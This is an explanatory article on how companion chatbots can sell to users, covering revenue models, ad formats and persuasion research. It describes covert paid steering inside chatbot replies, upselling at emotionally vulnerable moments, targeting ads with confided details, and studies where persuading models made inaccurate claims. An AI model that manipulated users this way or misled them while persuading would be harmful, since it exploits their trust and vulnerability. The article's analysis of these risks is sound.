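# Commercial persuasion by chatbots that people treat as companions

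## How a companion chatbot can sell

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship. Its users talk to it as they would to a friend, a partner or a confidant, often daily and sometimes for years. One way the companies behind these chatbots can earn income is through commercial influence, which is any attempt to use the chatbot to change what a user buys, pays for or keeps using, for a company's gain. People have long worried about salesmen who pose as friends, but a companion chatbot is a product that its owner can adjust for millions of users at once.

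*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces companion chatbots to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. ELIZA did little more than turn users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might, yet people confided in it. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic companion, and its operator claims about 660 million users, an unaudited figure. Replika followed in 2017, from a company whose founder had trained a model on a dead friend's messages. Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google researchers, let users write the characters themselves. By May 2026 it had more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

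People can come to treat a chatbot as a companion even if it isn't sold as one. They go to ChatGPT or Meta AI for help with an email or a recipe, and according to *FAQ on AI Companions*, by the market research firm EMARKETER, a sense of companionship can grow out of the usefulness and repetition. California and New York have both defined companion chatbots in law, using different tests. It is hard to say how many people treat chatbots this way. EMARKETER cites surveys in which 21% of adults worldwide had used AI tools for companionship and 72% of teenagers had done so at least once. The teenage figure includes people who tried it only once, so it is a poor guide to how many have formed a lasting bond.

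### The working parts

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Rijo distinguishes three things added to the model, which are a persona, a memory and a set of humanlike cues. The persona is a written description of a character, including a name, a temperament and a role such as "girlfriend" or "mentor". The memory stores what the user has said before. Each time the user writes something, software combines the persona description, the relevant memories, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text. The model continues that text, and the user sees the continuation as the reply.

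Humanlike cues are features that invite people to respond to a system as they would to a person, such as a name, a face, small talk or expressed feeling. Rijo summarises court documents from a December 2024 Texas case that list the cues at Character.AI, including typing indicators, an occasional "um", programmed pauses that imitate someone composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection. Rijo concludes that these features make users more likely to read the output as a person's without improving the answer. That seems right about a programmed "um", but it is harsh on voice, which some people need or prefer.

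The persona's stated role, the memory and the way of talking together present a chatbot as the user's friend, partner or teammate, which researchers can study as relational framing. A company can use the same features to sell products with very little extra engineering. Because the company supplies the persona as text, it can add a line such as "when sleep comes up, mention this brand", which can influence every later reply on the subject. The user never sees this line. The memory that lets a companion ask about someone's sister also holds that person's worries, tastes and plans, which is the kind of information advertisers pay for.

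### Where the money comes from

Companion services make money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Subscriptions are the most familiar source. Replika sells paid tiers, and Character.AI offered C.AI+ at $9.99 a month. In-app purchases include add-ons that extend what a character can do or change how it behaves. EMARKETER's guide describes advertising as the least developed of the three in dedicated companion apps and forecasts that it will grow.

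The reason to expect growth is that so few users pay. According to research that Rijo cites from Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, fewer than 5% of companion-app users subscribe. If 5% of Character.AI's twenty million monthly users had subscribed, they would have brought in about $10 million a month before the app stores took their cut. The other nineteen million would have paid no subscription, while every message they sent used computing power. A company in that position can restrict the free service, press free users harder to upgrade, or sell access to them. Simon makes the same argument about general assistants in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*: costs are very high, investors are impatient, most people do not pay for a chatbot, and many probably never will.

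Adverts on Character.AI can bring in money both from advertisers and from users who subscribe to avoid them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February 2026 many free users complained about adverts in the middle of conversations, and some said an advert had erased the message they were typing. A moderator attributed the mid-chat placement to a bug. The company then explained that adverts on the free tier help pay to run its AI systems, and pointed out that subscribers do not see the banners and pop-ups.

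The dedicated apps are still a small business. Rijo reports that consumers spent $82 million across the whole category in the first half of 2025, with the top tenth of apps taking 89% of the revenue. A year later, romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million in six months. Specialist firms have begun to supply these and other chatbots with other companies' adverts. One of them, Kontext, raised $10 million in April 2025 to place adverts inside AI conversations, and the advertising exchange PubMatic opened that space to automated buying that December.

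The larger sums are at ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing adverts in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people used the assistant each week, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, and adverts were available in 89 countries. The advertising business reached an annualised rate of $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports OpenAI's finance chief as saying that the rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales.

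An annualised rate scales a recent period's revenue up to twelve months, so a good week in November can make it overstate the full year's revenue. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2026 figure looks out of reach. The year's total comes to roughly $0.9 billion if we join the published rates with straight lines, start from the $100 million that Axios gave for the first two months, and generously hold December at the Cyber Monday pace.

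Outside forecasters also doubt the 2030 target. EMARKETER's *AI advertising booms as audiences and spending shift away from traditional search* forecast $0.96 billion in revenue from chatbot adverts in 2026, against $26.42 billion from adverts beside AI summaries in search engines. PPC Land (2026) reports that the firm forecasts just over $5 billion from chatbot adverts in the United States in 2030, about a tenth of what its analyst Nate Elliott thinks OpenAI is counting on there. One reason is that the price of ChatGPT adverts fell from an initial $60 per thousand views to $25 within nine weeks. In *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026*, Elliott (2026) estimates that more than 80% of this year's AI advertising will appear next to AI content, outside the conversation.

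Most of the conversational part of that money goes to general assistants, which some users have come to treat as friends. Little of it goes to dedicated companion apps, which earn mainly by selling users more of their own service.

### One night, five ways to sell

Suppose someone has talked to the same companion chatbot most evenings for three months. At one in the morning, they write that they have slept badly since a break-up. The chatbot replies kindly and mentions the former partner by name, because the name is in its memory store. At this point, the company could make money in at least five ways.

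1. Below the reply, set apart from it and marked "sponsored", the user sees an advert for a mattress.
2. The reply itself recommends a brand of mattress. The manufacturer has paid for this, and nothing on the screen tells the user so.
3. The reply offers a paid voice tier, with which the companion could "stay" until the user falls asleep.
4. The user clicks on an advert, and a new chat opens with an agent that the mattress brand runs.
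5. Nobody sells anything that night. The company records that this user sleeps badly and has just separated, and uses the record to aim adverts at them elsewhere.

OpenAI has chosen the labelled advert format. Its system matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which applies only to the company's own service, rules out adverts near sensitive topics such as health and mental health. Sleeplessness after a break-up plausibly falls under one of these, so this mattress advert might never appear in ChatGPT.

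The hidden recommendation is a form of steering, which means favouring a paid-for product in the wording or selection of the chatbot's own answers. Simon puts it at the far end of a range that begins with obvious banners. In his example, a user asks for the best coffee and one brand tops the list because it has paid, or the user asks for a picture of a modern kitchen and that brand's machine appears on the counter. He does not think this is the most likely future, because many countries already prohibit covert advertising and users who found out would be furious. It still belongs among the methods considered here because a company could do it cheaply and users would have the least evidence that it was happening.

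The voice tier involves no outside advertiser. Offering it is upselling, which means prompting the user to buy a paid tier, a feature or a virtual item inside the service. Unlike the mattress, which is the same product whoever recommends it, the voice tier gives the user more of the companion, and it is offered when the user least wants to be alone. The user can see the price and so knows that something is for sale, but it is less clear whether they hear the offer to "stay" as a sales line or as affection.

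In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, of September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", brands' agents that people can talk to after they click an advert in ChatGPT. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, adds that the test covers some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations. Even with the label, the new chat may look and sound much like the old one, and it is an open question how much of the user's trust in the companion carries over to the brand's agent.

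In the last version, the companion makes no sales pitch, but what people tell it is used to target adverts. ChatGPT offers a partial counterpart. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that, depending on the country and the user's settings, the advertising system may draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT as well as on the current chat. Those adverts still appear inside ChatGPT, and advertisers do not see the conversations. Using what someone confided to a companion to target adverts on other sites would go further, and the user would have almost no way to link those adverts to the conversation.

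### Effect and detection

The standard account of how people deal with sellers comes from Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They argued that earlier theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. People use their persuasion knowledge, meaning their beliefs about sellers' motives and tactics, to recognise selling and decide how to respond. The section *Persuasion and attitude change* in an online textbook lists its parts as beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, about how effective and fair those tactics are, and about one's own aims in the encounter. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as a kind of marketing literacy and credit the idea with a large body of research in consumer psychology and advertising.

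One feature of the model that matters for companions is that people's knowledge of persuasion has no effect until something brings it to mind. The textbook cites work by Campbell and Kirmani from 2000, which found that people's inferences about a selling motive depend on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A shop assistant's motive comes to mind at once because the setting is a reminder of it. A companion that has spent three months asking about someone's day provides no such reminder, and a person lying awake at one in the morning has little attention to spare. Under this model, the purpose of a label is to bring the knowledge to mind when the setting does not. Whether people behave as the model predicts around chatbots is a question for experiments.

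In Friestad and Wright's model, people can also cope with persuasion without resisting it, by using a sales attempt as information about the product and the seller. The sleepless user may see the word "sponsored", understand what it means, and buy the mattress because the old one sags.

Researchers therefore need to measure effectiveness and detection separately. Effectiveness is how much the influence changes behaviour, such as how many more people choose the mattress, or pay for the voice tier, than would have done so after the same conversation without the pitch. Measuring it requires a comparison group. Detection is whether users notice the influence and, in the stricter sense, can identify which product the company was promoting. Researchers measure this by questioning users afterwards, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask, since a question about hidden advertising can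 itself prompt suspicion.

How many users recognise an advert and how many buy the product can vary independently. A label might make nearly everyone aware of the advert without changing sales, and a recommendation that no user recognises as an advert might still sell nothing. The companion's friendly manner could affect only one of these, by making the pitch more convincing or by making it harder to recognise as a pitch. An experiment that compares a selling chatbot with a neutral one cannot show which of these happened, or whether the friendliness mattered at all, unless it also varies the friendliness.

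## The view that the relationship itself does the selling

Some people who work in consumer protection believe that a companion chatbot's friendliness makes a sales pitch more persuasive and harder to recognize. An early version of this argument came from staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In May 2023, Michael Atleson, a lawyer in its advertising division, published *The Luring Test*, a blog post warning companies against chatbots that exploit "unearned human trust".

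Atleson saw two sources for this trust. People tend to assume that a machine is neutral, and they tend to warm to one that writes "I" and uses emojis, until they feel that it understands them and is on their side. They may therefore trust a companion chatbot both for being impartial and for taking their side, but neither is a good reason to trust a recommendation that somebody has paid for.

Atleson's June 2024 post about companions, *Succor Borne Every Minute*, included a rule that companies should clearly mark paid content in a chat. Another rule was that they should not use people's attachment to a service to manipulate them into paying for more of it or going to affiliated businesses. Atleson applied this second rule to cancellations too, writing that a bot should not plead to stay switched on, as the computer HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The attachment rule goes further than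 the labelling rule because it would also cover open sales offers, such as the paid voice tier offered at one in the morning.

Both posts were staff advice without the force of law, and the FTC has since removed them. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them from Khan's time as chair. But in September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*.

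Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts made this argument on 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced that it would test adverts, in letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Markey (2026) argued that because chatbots often become a source of companionship, advertising could let companies "prey on the very relationships their systems have fostered". A promotion might look like a friend's recommendation or arrive when the user is emotionally vulnerable. He also worried that if someone talks to ChatGPT during a crisis and no advert appears, the advertising system might still draw on that conversation later. He acknowledged OpenAI's safeguards but thought that they left this possibility open.

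These warnings depend on a series of causal claims. Humanlike cues lead people to respond to a program socially. As these responses are repeated, people come to feel close to the companion and tell it more about themselves, so the company learns what they need and when they are at a low point. They also trust the companion, so they scrutinize its recommendations less. If all of these claims are true, the relationship helps the company target its pitch and makes the user less likely to resist it.

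### Social responses to machines

The first step has a long experimental record. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people treat computers, television and new media like real people and places. Researchers call the part about computers the "computers are social actors" theory. Under the theory, people can respond this way without mistaking a computer for a person. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called the responses mindless, meaning that people apply social rules without considering whether they fit.

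*Mobile Health Interventions* (Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma, 2019) reviews several of the experiments. In one, people completed a tutorial on a computer and then rated its performance. Those who did the rating on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used another computer or paper, though they later denied being polite. In another, people played a guessing game in which the computer praised their suggestions. Some knew that the praise was preprogrammed and unrelated to what they had typed, but they still felt better and rated the computer more highly than people who saw a neutral message. Their responses did not differ from those of people who believed the praise was sincere.

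The flattery result is the more troubling of the two for anyone worried about companion chatbots selling things. If people respond to kind words they know are automatic, reminding them that their companion is a machine may not change much.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) came closer to measuring persuasion. The researchers asked 56 undergraduates to rank twelve items, including a flashlight, a pistol and a mirror, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged information with a computer, whose ranking differed from the student's by a fixed rule. An item the student had placed second, for example, came fifth on the computer's list. Afterwards the student ranked the items again, and the researchers measured how close the final ranking was to the computer's.

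The researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Independently of this, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. The shared evaluation affected every measure. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and conformed more to its ranking, even though everyone saw the same information. The team name had no detectable effect on any measure.

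Based on the published statistics, the shared evaluation raised conformity by roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation. That is a large effect, but with 28 students on each side of the comparison, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4. Nass and colleagues argued that the small sample did not explain the null result for the team name. That is too confident, since their data could still fit an effect of half a standard deviation.

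Later accounts sometimes confuse the two treatments. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of online health programmes, describes people as cooperating more with a computer because they share its team colour, but the colour had no effect in this experiment. A company can easily call its chatbot a friend, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the name alone would sell anything. A persona that produces lines about getting through a break-up together suggests a common stake, which is closer to the treatment that worked. Applying the result to companions is still an inference, because the students had no lasting relationship with the computer and bought nothing from it.

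Several papers also give reason to doubt how far the early results extend. Grekin and colleagues judge the effects across this literature to be small, and smaller than people's responses to one another. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people behaved differently in a text conversation when they believed their partner was human. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, cite evidence that desktop computers are now too mundane for people to see as social actors. The old experiments could understate the effect of a fluent chatbot, because it is very different from a 1996 workstation running a script. They could also overstate it if people have become used to talking machines.

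### Closeness and disclosure

Hwang and colleagues use two older theories to explain how a social response can become a relationship. The first concerns parasocial relationships, the one-sided but emotionally charged bonds that Horton and Wohl described between audiences and people on television and radio. A companion chatbot, unlike a television presenter, replies. The second is social penetration theory, which says that people grow closer by telling each other about themselves and share more as they grow closer, so if the same happens with a chatbot, a company only has to start the process.

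Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested one way for a computer to start a relationship with a person. The computer asked people personal questions, such as what they felt most guilty about. Some people saw only the questions. Others first read a remark about the computer, for instance that it sometimes crashed at the worst possible time for no apparent reason. Before the question about their biggest disappointment in life, this second group read that the computer was rarely used to its full potential. As Grekin and colleagues recount, the people who read these remarks gave more and longer answers and felt more attracted to the computer. In a second experiment, more relevant to sellers, Moon found that intimate exchanges can affect how consumers behave in later interactions.

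People will also reveal a good deal without any show of intimacy. In *Disclosure decisions*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,276 people eighteen questions on subjects such as drug use, sexual preferences and medical conditions. They used 27 versions of an online questionnaire and recorded what people disclosed, which is better evidence than what people say they would disclose. People revealed more when the invasive questions came late and when a statement justified the request, and they tended to copy what they believed most others had done. A company could use all of these effects in an ordinary form, without a chatbot that acts as a companion.

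Wang (2026), in *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, varied warmth directly. In an online survey, 360 people read about a fictitious dispute with a seller and then read a matter-of-fact, mildly sympathetic or very sympathetic reply from an AI legal assistant. The researchers had drafted the replies with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and edited them so that the legal advice matched. The participants then wrote what they would add if the conversation continued, and coders scored their answers for personal details that the case did not need. The average score rose from about 1.0 after the matter-of-fact reply to 6.1 after the most sympathetic one, while the amount of relevant information stayed the same. The extra details, such as family tensions and money worries, were of little use for legal advice but might interest an advertiser.

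The most sympathetic reply also invited people to say more about their background, so participants may just have done as the text asked. Two researchers rated how strongly each reply encouraged disclosure on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the matter-of-fact reply 1.2 and the most sympathetic one 4.2. Wang's results were consistent with warmth making people feel closer and closeness making them less guarded, but the statistical analysis cannot separate the effect of closeness from the effect of the invitation. A companion app can use both closeness and invitations, so the distinction matters more for the theory than for the user's privacy. Participants were also discussing a dispute that someone else had invented, which is easier to be open about than a real one.

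Other research suggests that people may confide in a machine because it is a machine. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes work by Sundar and colleagues, who found that people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they thought a machine would handle the information more securely. It also describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which job applicants were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a warm, cheerful one. Neither result fits well with the idea that people confide in a chatbot because it is friendly.

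Attempts to repeat Moon's technique with chatbots have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot when its messages included disclosures of its own. But *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (October 2026) cites work in which even deep, reciprocal disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), the benefits depend on whether the disclosure seems relevant and appropriate. Relevance should be easier to achieve for a companion chatbot that has stored three months of evening conversations with a user than for one the user has just met.

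Nearly all of these experiments involve a single sitting. Hwang and colleagues instead surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. How they saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

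This study bears on whether trust in a companion might carry over to a brand's agent after the user clicks an advert. Its findings could mean that the bond carries over, or that some people come to see any chatbot as a companion after a few conversations, in which case the original bond contributes nothing. The study cannot easily distinguish between these explanations because all the participants already had companions. It also examined perceptions rather than purchases.

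### From closeness to a sale

A company that stores a conversation can search it, so it can easily learn what a user has disclosed. Markey pointed out in the letter to Anthropic that Meta had already announced plans to use conversations with its chatbot to personalise adverts on Facebook and Instagram. It is less clear how much this knowledge adds to sales. Markey assumes that the same pitch works better at a vulnerable moment than on a good day. That seems likely for a mattress after a bad night's sleep, but the experiments on closeness and disclosure do not test it.

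The best-known early test of whether small talk builds trust took place in a sales setting. Bickmore and Cassell (2001) built REA, an animated on-screen estate agent. Human estate agents often chat with clients to make it less awkward to ask about money. REA's software estimated how close the client and the agent had become, and used small talk to raise that estimate before asking about the client's finances. Compared with a version that kept to business, the small talk raised trust among extroverts but not among introverts. The 2024 review of health messaging cites Bickmore's wider work as showing that small talk also increases rapport and self-disclosure.

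The difference between extroverts and introverts strengthens the case against companion selling. An experiment that assigns strangers to a chatty agent averages over people who like the chat and people who don't. On a companion app, people who find the manner off-putting presumably leave within days, so the company ends up selling to the people on whom it works. The average effect among strangers could therefore underestimate the effect on committed users.

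An experiment with online shoppers also supports this view, though its comparison was less careful. Chattaraman and colleagues, whose study Grekin and colleagues summarise, asked 60 older adults to buy a set of clothing on a mock website. An animated assistant called Gina helped half of them. Those shoppers reported more social support, more trust and a stronger intention to use the shop, and the statistical analysis suggested that the sense of support had produced the trust. But because the other half had no assistant, Gina's practical help might explain the difference just as well as Gina's manner does.

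Trust does not always lead to influence, either. Grekin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lee and Nass, who showed undergraduates the opinions of fictional participants. The opinions appeared in a plain text box, beside a stick figure, or with a fully animated character. The students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy, yet they conformed most to the opinions in the plain text box.

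The last part of the argument is that trust lowers scrutiny. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes a July 2026 FTC proposal that cites one AI developer's finding that consumers accepted AI output without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. That fits Atleson's worry about unearned trust, but if people hardly check what a general assistant tells them, a companion's friendliness can't reduce their checking much further. Friendliness might still affect whether people notice a seller's motive, which the 90% figure doesn't measure.

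Experiments support the early links, though mostly with scripted systems and often with small samples, while the later links rest largely on inference. Another difficulty is that effects shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose there are four links, from humanlike cues to social response, closeness, trust and finally buying, and that at each link a rise of one standard deviation in the cause raises the effect by 0.3 standard deviations. A one-standard-deviation increase in humanlike cues would then raise buying by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008 standard deviations, which almost no experiment could detect. With 0.6 at each link, buying would rise by about 0.13 standard deviations.

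Someone who holds Atleson's or Markey's view could fairly reply that the calculation assumes a single exposure and a single route of persuasion. A companion talks to its user every evening, and what the company learns gives it a second route besides trust. The company can also test different wordings on millions of people and keep whichever sells best, which a researcher with 56 students and one script cannot do.

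## The view that arguments persuade and a humanlike manner adds little

Someone who has slept badly for weeks may buy a mattress because a chatbot explains that it suits people who sleep on their side, costs $200 less than similar models and comes with a hundred-night trial. The chatbot's kindness may play no part in the decision. If most sales happen this way, a company gains more by giving its chatbot better arguments for products than by strengthening users' attachment to it. This view is also simpler than Atleson's and Markey's warnings, because it assumes only that people hear reasons to buy and find them convincing.

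### Arguments and their source

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the standard account of when arguments persuade people and when the speaker's manner does. They argued that people who care about a decision, and have the time and knowledge to think it through, weigh the arguments and are persuaded only if they are strong. People who care less, or who are tired or distracted, rely more on shortcuts such as how much they like or trust the speaker. Liking the speaker should therefore matter least for expensive purchases that people think about carefully, and most for cheap, impulsive ones.

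This makes the view more plausible for a $900 mattress than for a paid voice tier that costs a few dollars and is offered at one in the morning. With the voice tier, the companion's warmth is both a reason to buy and a reason to like the seller, so argument and manner are harder to separate.

Schwede, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Chatbots Be Persuasive?*, showed 288 German-speaking adults a screenshot of a chatbot recommending headphones. Some read only about the product's good features, while others also read about a minor drawback. Admitting the drawback made people more inclined to buy, but only if the chatbot wrote in a warm or a competent style. The warm style worked by making the chatbot seem more convincing, and the competent style by making the recommendation seem more convincing. So manner mattered here, although the conversation was invented and participants had no money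 at stake.

### Information in political conversations

The best evidence for the argument view comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these final ratings and those of people who had no such conversation.

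In each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. The model moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Another instruction was to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens at length before arguing. This is the closest of the eight to how a companion behaves, and it moved opinion less than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

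Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the conversations, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across experimental conditions, differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The correlation between density and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of that relationship is very uncertain.

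Personalisation had little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, education, party and other details. On average, this added 0.43 points, about as much as one or two extra factual claims. Personalisation added no more than one point under any method. This is discouraging for a company if its companion's advantage is that it knows the user.

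The models' claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make things up did not increase persuasion, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. A chatbot that sells by argument can still mislead people, as a friendly one can.

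### Later tests

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) further supports the argument view. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, it became no more persuasive than a human. People also felt somewhat less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but these ratings fell only about half as much as those for informational content. People rated the limited AI as more humanlike even though it was less persuasive, which is hard to explain if seeming human is what persuades.

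The same researchers point out that people may judge a case to be strong because it has many arguments, without weighing each one. That would be a shortcut in Petty and Cacioppo's terms. A user who buys a mattress because the chatbot listed twelve facts about foam may not have thought any harder than one who buys it because the chatbot was friendly.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to replicate the benefit of Hackenburg and colleagues' facts-and-evidence instruction. They used the same wording in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall advantage. In the second experiment, the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by about 20 percentage points when simply told to persuade, compared with 11 when told to rely on information.

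Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Opinions tended to change more in conversations with more rapport and affirmation, but not in those with more sources and numbers. This is weak evidence that the friendly manner persuaded people, because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. A chatbot can more easily affirm someone who is already starting to agree with it, so the agreement may have produced the rapport.

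### From politics to shopping

Evidence from political conversations could understate how useful personalisation is in shopping. Knowing that someone sleeps hot and has a bad back can help identify a mattress that suits them better, which is a good argument for buying it, whereas knowing their age and party does little to make a tax policy better for them. A companion's memory might therefore help it sell through better arguments, without the user's affection playing any part.

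People also risk very little by changing a survey answer, whereas a purchase costs money. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid to talk about politics, and the researchers doubt that many people would sit through such dense conversations in ordinary life. But chatbots can influence shopping choices, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) found when people shopped for books.

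A large field trial comes closer to isolating the effect of what a selling chatbot writes. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Visitors got either Javo or a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, with the same chat window, greeting and statement that it was an AI. Among people who started a chat, those who got Javo were 21.6% more likely to go on to buy, book or become a sales lead. Javo asked about people's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and more often tied its recommendation to a need the customer had mentioned.

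Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent statistical review or public registration. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot and by 16.9% compared with the general-purpose one, which would mean, oddly, that the general-purpose chatbot lowered revenue per visitor by about 6%. That may be statistical noise, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact numbers. The two models also wrote their own replies, so their tone may have differed even though the chat window was identical.

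### When a humanlike manner costs sales

The case for building a bond in order to sell looks weaker still if a humanlike manner sometimes puts buyers off. People who make this argument often cite *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls about loan renewals from human workers or chatbots. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers knew from the start that they were talking to a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic.

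This result shows how much less persuasive a humanlike voice can become once people know it belongs to a chatbot. But it fits poorly with the argument view, because the chatbot was just as competent when customers knew what it was, and it was their opinion of the speaker that changed. The result is also less relevant to companions, whose users generally know from the start that they are talking to a machine. For them, the comparable revelation would be that the companion earns money from its recommendations.

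Knowing that a seller is a machine may also put customers off buying less than it used to. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers who had more experience with AI. In Tannenbaum's trial, 11.26% of the people who chatted with the openly artificial Javo went on to buy, book or become a lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. However, those people had chosen to open a chat, while Luo and colleagues' customers received a call they hadn't asked for, so the difference between the studies may be due more to the setting than to the passage of time.

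Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, also studied unrequested calls, made to 11,000 truck drivers to get them to accept orders from a freight platform. Saying at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced responses by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words increased the drivers' willingness to accept an order by more than 10%, and the humanlike features still helped when the chatbot identified itself. Filler words add nothing to the content of an offer, so this is direct evidence against the claim that manner makes no difference.

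Evidence from debt collection also suggests that the speaker matters. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to repay overdue debts, and found the AI callers substantially less effective. They suggest that a promise to a machine may feel less binding. If so, a companion chatbot might do better than an AI debt collector, because its users have more of a relationship with it and may feel more bound by what they promise.

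### Anger and raised expectations

A humanlike manner can also backfire by making people expect too much. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) began with 461,689 customer-service chats at a telephone company, 34,639 of which customers had rated. Customers who used angry words were less satisfied if they addressed the chatbot by name, but there was no detectable difference in satisfaction among customers who showed no anger.

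The researchers then ran experiments in which people imagined having a problem with a camera order. Some dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center" and others with "Jamie", who had a face and wrote "I". In one experiment, angry participants rated their willingness to buy at 2.7 out of 7 after talking to Jamie and 3.6 after using the automated centre. Calm participants showed no significant difference. People expected more of Jamie before the chat but judged the two equally capable afterwards. The harm disappeared when Jamie solved the problem or warned people at the start not to expect too much.

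These results are tentative. Across the studies, tests of whether anger or an unsolved problem changed the effect gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.07, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. A test of whether raised expectations did more damage among angry people than among calm ones was inconclusive. In a further experiment, sad participants rated their satisfaction with the humanlike chatbot at 2.5 out of 5, against 1.9 for the automated one. Someone upset after a break-up is probably more like those participants than like a customer with a broken camera.

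### Resistance and betrayal

Friendly selling can also fail by provoking reactance, the urge to resist when people sense pressure on their freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm described it in 1966. People may reject a good offer just to avoid being pushed. Friendliness could make the pressure worse, since refusing a companion may feel ruder than closing an advert.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, observed something like this resistance when they reused the design of Hackenburg and colleagues' political study with 1,500 people. Their chatbot, which used facts and evidence, moved opinion by 12.6 points. Showing people the chatbot's instructions to persuade them cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions silently argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder out of 100, but they were not significantly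 angrier. These results fit a sceptical assessment of the arguments better than angry defiance.

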